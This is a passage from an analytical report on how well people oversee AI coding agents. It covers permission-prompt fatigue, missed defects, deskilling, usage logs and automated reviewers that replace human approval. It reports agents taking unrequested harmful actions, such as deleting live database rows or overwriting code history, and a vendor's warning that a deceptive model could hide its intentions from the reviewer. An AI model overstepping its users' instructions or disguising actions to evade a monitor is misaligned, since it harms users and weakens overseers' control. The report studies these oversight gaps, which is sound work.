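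Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made automated review the default for most individual and team plans, a change that lets its agents work longer without interruption. It had already argued in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that permission prompts lead to approval fatigue. This interest doesn't make the result wrong, and modest flaws in the design couldn't account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog in August 2026, accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

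Some testers may have read the command without understanding it, like the programmer whose prompt showed only a script's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of them.

### Hidden defects in finished code

A programmer who lets an agent run without interruption has to judge the finished work instead of the individual commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 programmers, who each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a blatant defect that made the built-in checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic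 functionality.

In one task, the agent's code had to total each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had resolved the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had resolved it. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved.

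The researchers also traced what participants did before they handed in defective code. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 29, the participant never checked a risk specific to the task. Six of these relied on the built-in checks alone, and the rest did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
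- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Most of the participants who missed a defect had therefore done some checking, and would have looked diligent in a log of their activity.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The overall correlation was statistically significant, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold up, they suggest that people learn to oversee code by programming rather than by delegating. That matters for the feedback loop, because delegation reduces how much they program.

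Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. The time on resolved tasks includes repairing the defect after finding it, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the others. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which may reflect reading and thinking.

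Participants in the study resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The natural interpretation is that a visible failure makes people alert and a single success makes them relax again.

That interpretation is fragile. Only six people contributed to the 9% figure, and the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), although it survived an adjustment for task difficulty. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not a blatant one had come first, so 50% is only slightly better than the usual rate, while 9% is far worse. It isn't clear why people who had seen a failure and then a success should do so much worse than people who had seen no failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

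After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defects more often. Some of this improvement may come from practice or from suspicion. One participant said the first results had made them think there might be a trap. Anthropic's testers received no such feedback and did worse as their sessions went on. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that feedback made the difference, but reviewers evidently don't always get worse over a session.

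The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Four of every six tasks contained an error, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than users of a reliable agent would.

Even reviewers with no other task can struggle to recognise a wrong answer. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. One program had to list the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1, but the faulty assertion stated that the result must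 contain two 1s. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both.

These participants judged only ten items each, because people in a pilot began to lose attention after ten. They knew that their only task was to assess correctness, and errors were common in the items. The difficulty of understanding unfamiliar code therefore explains their poor performance better than tiredness or trust in a reliable machine does.

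Kaufman and Murali also tested whether explanations help. Each assertion came with an accurate comment, one of three kinds of flawed comment, or no comment. Comments did not help overall. Participants were less accurate with flawed comments than with accurate ones, but more confident than with no comment. This gives some experimental support to Mitchell and colleagues' claim that explanations can increase misplaced trust, at least when the explanations are wrong.

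### Why people miss errors

Reviewers do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

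| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common errors were | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in permission prompts | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | A silent defect in one task out of three, and a visible one in another | 39% of silent defects |
| Kaufman and Murali | Single lines of code about a program's result | Half of the items | 49% |
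| Yan | Plain-language descriptions of actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

Yan's participants had two advantages. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including any amount of money or recipient, and participants never went more than a few minutes without seeing an unwanted action. But the 59.6% doesn't measure detection alone, because a person can notice that an action goes beyond the request and still want it. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although no one had asked it to.

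Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could produce these results. One is automation bias, but it fits only a few of the misses in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, mainly the five in which participants had evidence of the defect in front of them. In most of the other misses, participants never produced any evidence of the defect.

Those misses look more like complacency, which means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automated system while they did other tasks. Participants noticed fewer of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment, and one described examining an AI system's work at first, then handing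 the work over after seeing that the system did a good job. The formula for the value of a check implies that checking less is reasonable unless the user has overestimated the system's reliability or underestimated the stakes.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even without automation. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

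Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why this happens. Each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions tend to look more suspicious than harmless ones, but the two overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold. If p is the share of actions that are harmful and k is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, she makes the best trade-off by objecting when

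P(impression | harmful) / P(impression | harmless) > k(1 − p)/p.

The rarer harm is, the stronger a reviewer's impression of it has to be before she objects. In Yan's data, participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the requested ones. Suppose that their impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of action, and that they set their threshold for objecting according to the formula. If only one action in fifty were unrequested, the same people, with the same priorities and ability and no more tired, would block about 5% of the unrequested actions and almost none of the requested ones.

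The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats all participants as one average person and real people don't adjust their thresholds so precisely. But it means a low detection rate is weak evidence of lost ability. It also suggests that overseers miss a larger share of the remaining errors as an agent becomes more reliable, even if their skill doesn't change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which would counter this by keeping p high.

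Haste is another explanation of the rare-target effect. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their previous answer, they corrected most of their misses, having seen the target but already pressed the key. Someone reviewing AI work may likewise click "approve" a moment too soon, and then it matters a lot whether the command can still be undone.

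Complacency, rarity, fatigue and incomprehension could all have contributed to Anthropic's 13.6%. An experiment could separate them by independently varying how many prompts people see, how many of those prompts are dangerous and how clearly the prompts describe the effects. Anthropic's experiment varied at most the number of prompts, and Yan's participants differed from Anthropic's testers on all three factors.

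### Pairing a person with an AI reviewer

Having a person and an AI system review the same work may produce worse results than relying on the better reviewer alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

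The effect of pairing people with an AI system depended on which was better at the task. Adding the AI system tended to improve on people's performance where people were better, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI system was better. Pairing also reduced performance on tasks that involved making a decision, but not on tasks that involved creating something. Reviewing an agent's action is a decision, and the AI system was far better at it in Anthropic's experiment, so the meta-analysis suggests that adding a person would make the result worse. However, the experiments it covers date from before mid-2023, and few of them resemble the supervision of an agent that takes many steps.

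In Yan's more recent study, an AI model first screened the 18 actions for 44 of the participants. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three of the eleven that the user needed. Participants approved nearly all of the needed actions passed to them, so 96.9% of needed actions went ahead overall, but they also approved 46% of the unrequested ones.

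Whether the person made the result worse depends on how harmful an unrequested action is compared with a blocked task, and on who makes the final decision. If either reviewer can block an action, the pair catches at least as many harmful actions as the better reviewer would alone, but each reviewer's false alarms also block harmless actions. If the person can overrule the AI reviewer, the pair can catch fewer harmful actions than the better reviewer would alone. So when a company says a person reviews whatever its AI reviewer flags, that person may be there mainly to let useful work through.

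People may not notice that their supervision has become weaker. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for the assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They mostly chose "ask", and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action, yet they felt just as much in control. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

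### Skill after weeks or months

The experiments so far can't show whether working with AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. A decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep, and a stricter threshold for raising an alarm may relax as soon as errors become more common. Skill loss is slower and harder to reverse. The best-known evidence for it comes from doctors who use AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies.

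In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had the system's help. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

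The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before.

Because the clinics didn't introduce AI at random, something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed these clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates were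 high by chance.

Another of the study's results complicates the skill-loss explanation. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without it before. Either the AI system failed to make up for the doctors' decline or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had declined, and argue that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits because the unassisted doctors in those trials had declined too. But the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which matter most for cancer, didn't change.

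Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors reallocate their skills when a machine reliably takes over part of a task. For example, a doctor whose AI system marks growths might put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel wall. On this view, the change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong.

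*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the clinics took it away. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

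| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to it than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a moderate loss but excludes one as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different things.

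The inexperienced doctors' result is less informative. Their last-phase colonoscopies came, on average, about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both results could be right, because the studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deterioration may disappear once the AI system is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention without having lost their skill. That would be more encouraging for people who plan to retrain overseers than for people who rely on them today, since most overseers of AI agents use agents constantly.

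Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners who rely on agents may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by randomly assigning 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used AI to learn scored 17% lower. The gap was 4.15 points on a 27-point scale, according to Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user did worse than about three quarters of the people who had learned without it.

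The AI users finished the tasks in a median of about 19.5 minutes and the others in about 23, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin report that AI use impaired people's conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Someone overseeing a coding agent needs all three. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, also says in its summary that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide AI output. The finding that AI use impaired these skills runs against the company's commercial interest, unlike its result about permission prompts.

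*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that participants who delegated the coding to the assistant scored lowest. Shen and Tamkin also identified patterns of use that preserved learning, in which participants kept thinking about the problem themselves. But they didn't randomly assign these patterns, so people who learn well may simply use AI differently.

With only 52 people, the estimate is imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz came right after a short exercise, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up with a few more days of practice. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critical commentary, criticizes the paper for hardly discussing research on learning. The participants were also learning a new skill, so the trial provides no evidence that experienced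 programmers lose the skills they have.

These studies of skill apply to link 3 only by analogy. The doctors used a tool that highlights possible growths on a screen, and the developers used an assistant while learning, but neither group oversaw an agent that acts by itself over many steps. No published study appears to have followed the same overseers of AI agents for months and measured how many errors they catch. Dissanayake and colleagues call for longer studies of how oversight changes as users get to know and trust their agents. The evidence so far is mostly personal accounts. For example, one interviewee in their study felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

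## Usage records and surveys of people who supervise AI agents

Records of real use cover months of people's own work, which experiments seldom do, so they can show whether people withdraw supervision (link 2 of the loop). They are much weaker evidence about link 3, because a log includes only the errors that someone noticed.

### What changes as users gain experience

The largest of these records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the programming interface (API) through which other companies use its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

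Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent never has to ask for permission. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

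The increase in auto-approval doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became more willing to delegate. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start, and more cautious people may have left after trying the agent a few times. Anthropic adds that some users may have taken a while to set the product up the way they wanted.

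Use of the API shows a similar pattern. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude itself classified how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. When the researchers checked these labels by hand, the "no involvement" labels were nearly always right, but Claude had sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when none was involved, so both figures are upper bounds.

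### Better-aimed supervision or withdrawal

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users approve every action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people focus their attention where it is most useful, and link 2 of the loop is somewhat weaker.

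Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions, gives this some support. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with users who were experts in the subject ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices.

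The less reassuring interpretation is that users are supervising less closely and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions therefore steer the work or save time without preventing any harm.

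Counting interruptions per turn may also overstate how closely experienced users supervise, because their turns may contain more actions. In the follow-up study, each instruction led to about five actions in novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by the same amount, new users interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The comparison is rough, because expertise in a subject isn't the same as experience with the product, but it shows that interruptions could rise per turn while falling per action.

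Both interpretations may be true of the same person. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Participants described setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and reviewing the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, what consequences an action could have, and how much time they had. The same programmer might direct her attention well by checking less closely when a mistake would be harmless, and withdraw from oversight by checking less closely to meet a deadline.

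To tell whether users are supervising agents more selectively or simply supervising them less, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record what was at stake in each session. If users are becoming more selective, they should reserve auto-approval for work that is easy to undo, and the share of seriously harmful actions they stop in time should hold steady or rise with experience. If they are supervising less, that share should fall and auto-approval should spread to risky work. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible, but it doesn't report how closely people supervise those actions. Researchers would also need to know how many harmful actions occurred to measure the share that users stop. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest could help here too, because researchers would know how many they had planted.

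### Why agents run for longer

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. It should have jumped with each release if people let agents run longer purely because the models had improved. Anthropic concludes that other factors contributed, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, and that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy.

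However, users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also produce a gradual rise. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, though nothing suggests that the models had got worse. This is better evidence that turn length depends on more than capability. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers accounted for half of all turns and never ran long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, and the figure would drop even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also suspects that people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

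Turn length is a poor measure of lost oversight, because someone may be watching during a long turn, and a faster model can do more unsupervised work in a shorter one. It does show, though, that some users had stopped approving actions one by one.

### A check from outside the company

Anthropic's records cover only its own products, and its own model did most of the classifying. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat*, a public dataset from open-source programmers who agreed to log their work with coding agents.

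In this dataset, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, but in another 45.7% they corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported that something had failed. Most of the supervision visible in these logs therefore happens after the agent stops, so a count of interruptions misses it. Supervision after the fact is often good enough for code, which people can still change, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted a database.

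The programmers also left more of the coding to the agent. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% about eight months later. In these sessions, users kept 65% of the lines the agent produced, compared with 56% in sessions where both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more because the output was better or because they scrutinized it less. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves, so better output can't be the whole explanation unless the agents were doing work unusually prone to such flaws.

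About 69% of the dataset comes from Claude Code, so it is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Its contributors are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions. A language model labelled the objections.

### How one product stopped asking

The history of Claude Code's permission prompts shows users and the company each reducing human approval.

| Date | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
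| 2025 | By default, the agent asks before every file edit and command. |
| October 2025 | A sandbox, or sealed-off workspace, lets it do more without asking. |
| March 2026 | An automated reviewer, called auto mode, becomes available as an optional preview. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode available to all users. |
| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. |
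| September 2026 | A new version makes it the default on every plan in the terminal and in a popular code editor. |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most of its other Claude apps. |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default as deliberately conservative, with the main drawback that users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

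Many users had meanwhile set up ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had a rule such as "allow anything that starts with python". Anthropic considers rules like this practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

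Many users already had little automated review or careful human review, so the company wasn't choosing between the two for everyone. Auto mode adds oversight for people who had been skipping the checks, and it also suspends the broadest of users' own rules while it is on. But the new default mainly affects people who had never changed the setting. Someone who had chosen to skip all checks keeps that choice and may see a single prompt offering to switch. A programmer who had left manual approval on and read every command no longer approves each one herself unless she changes the setting back.

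Auto mode sends proposed actions to a second AI model for review, except file edits inside the project. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic reported in March that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

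At that point, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August it justified the new default by comparing auto mode with what users and paid testers did, including the testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two statements are compatible, but the August justification depends on how careless the typical user is.

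People still approve some actions. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's current documentation for the product, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Some deletions of critical files never go through automatically.

The new default also makes later usage records harder to interpret. Until August, users had to turn on auto-approval, so a rise in its use reflected their choices. Now it is on unless they turn it off. By September, Aleinikov (2026), a cloud engineer, was describing auto mode as the default in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Any later rise in unattended work will partly reflect that setting, even if nobody's trust has grown.

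### Approvals, plans and harm in Anthropic's data

One of Anthropic's arguments for the new default was that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, which doesn't tire, approves about 99% of the requests it examines. The increase from 93% to 97% is slightly stronger evidence, because users who write rules for routine commands should see fewer routine prompts and so refuse a larger share of the rest. But better models may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands, and the mix of users changed.

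By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for whole tasks. This suggests that people scrutinise an agent's work when they are asked about their own goals in ordinary language. It also fits the finding that people make most of the planning decisions themselves. However, a user who rejects a plan may want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. Plan review can also be less independent than it seems. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which, 86% of the time, professional analysts went along with whichever option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

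Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

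This comparison has the advantage of drawing on real work, where users had something to lose. But it covers only flagged sessions, and the share of those that turn out harmful depends on how many harmless ones the system flags. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. Suppose also that the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer and contained more actions that looked suspicious. The harmful share would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes were equally safe.

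Users also chose their own mode at the time. People who worked on live databases may have kept manual approval because mistakes there could do serious damage, so the manual group would have had more chances for serious harm. The people who tried a new feature may also have been more skilled. Measuring the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode would remove the flagging problem, and randomly assigning the mode would remove the self-selection problem. Anthropic, which controls the default setting, could run such a trial.

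### Other vendors

OpenAI took a similar approach a month after Anthropic's preview. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and people had to deal with the other three.

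OpenAI's staff had found similar ways around the prompts, and a sizeable minority let Codex run any command that began with "python". In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer won't stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is sent to the reviewer.

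OpenAI seems to have been slower to change the default. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a guide from May, notes that approvals still went to the user unless they changed a setting. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), the company added a command-line option in August to send approvals to the automated reviewer, which made switching easier but still left it to the user.

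Salerno and colleagues cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could see little of. So the shift isn't unique to Anthropic, but two companies that compete for the same programmers and face the same complaints provide little independent evidence of what users need.

### What programmers report

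Usage records can't show what happens when a colleague reviews an agent's code, but researchers can ask engineers about it in surveys. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it.

Formal human review was still the norm: 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it becomes part of the product. An earlier report from LeadDev found that 57% of organisations required people to review all such code. But the reviews seem shallow. In the newer survey, 58% said reviewers understand what a change is for but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as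 well as human-written ones. Many of these reviewers have a formal role in oversight but lack the understanding it requires, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

The volume of code is one likely cause. Half of the respondents said that the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that the changes had got bigger. If both number and size rose by 25%, there would be 56% more code to read. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev, in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier, though each line may still get less attention if the amount of code grew faster than the review time.

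At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review code that the same agents wrote, the arrangement most exposed to the shared blind spots that worry Ghanem. Of the respondents, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which catches false alarms but not errors the tool misses.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review as a separate tool, so it benefits from the findings that reviewers are overwhelmed and that agents check their own work. This doesn't make the answers false, but the choice of questions and respondents may have favoured those findings.

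People also judge their own oversight poorly, as the confidence ratings in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research that found reviewers didn't review AI-generated code the way they said they would. The LeadDev respondents were often describing their colleagues' habits, which they may know even less about than their own. Their answers are better evidence of workload and company policy than of how many defects get through.

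### Should people stop reading the code?

Some programmers think reading every line of generated code is no longer worth it. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice of two years earlier to do so. He still wants some review of every change and a person responsible for the decision to release it. But he argues that automated review, tests and monitoring can do much of what reading used to do, and that a person can decide which changes deserve a careful look. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code and says he isn't neutral.

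In his view, how quickly a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. This is selective checking again, applied to finished code. The online shop's programmer could stop reading changes to a banner quite early, because she can see whether the banner looks right and restore the old one in a minute. Code that issues refunds should be read for longer, because a subtle error might pass its tests and pay out money for weeks.

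In practice, people may also no longer be able to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. A rule that people must read every line would then lead to a lot of skimming that managers mistake for review.

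Osmani himself makes two of the better arguments for the other side. Engineers could certify the code generators that programmers have long relied on without reading their output, because the same input always gave the same output. An AI agent may produce different code each time from the same input, so a good record on past changes is a weaker guarantee for the next one.

He also cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. In most of the others, reviewers taught, shared context or suggested better approaches. An automated reviewer that finds every bug would therefore replace only part of what reviewers do. One comment about a defect can prevent an outage, so the percentages don't measure the value of each kind of comment, but they suggest that a team that stops reading its own code will understand it less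 well. That would matter for link 3, because someone has to recognise when the automated checks are wrong.

The change may also happen without anyone deciding on it. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros, another company that sells to software teams, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. It says that reviewers couldn't keep up, so unread code got through until that became normal, and that disciplined teams fared no better than others. A rise of 31.3% could be small in absolute terms, for example from 4% of changes to 5.3%. But if the explanation is right, these teams began merging unread code before they had built anything to replace review.

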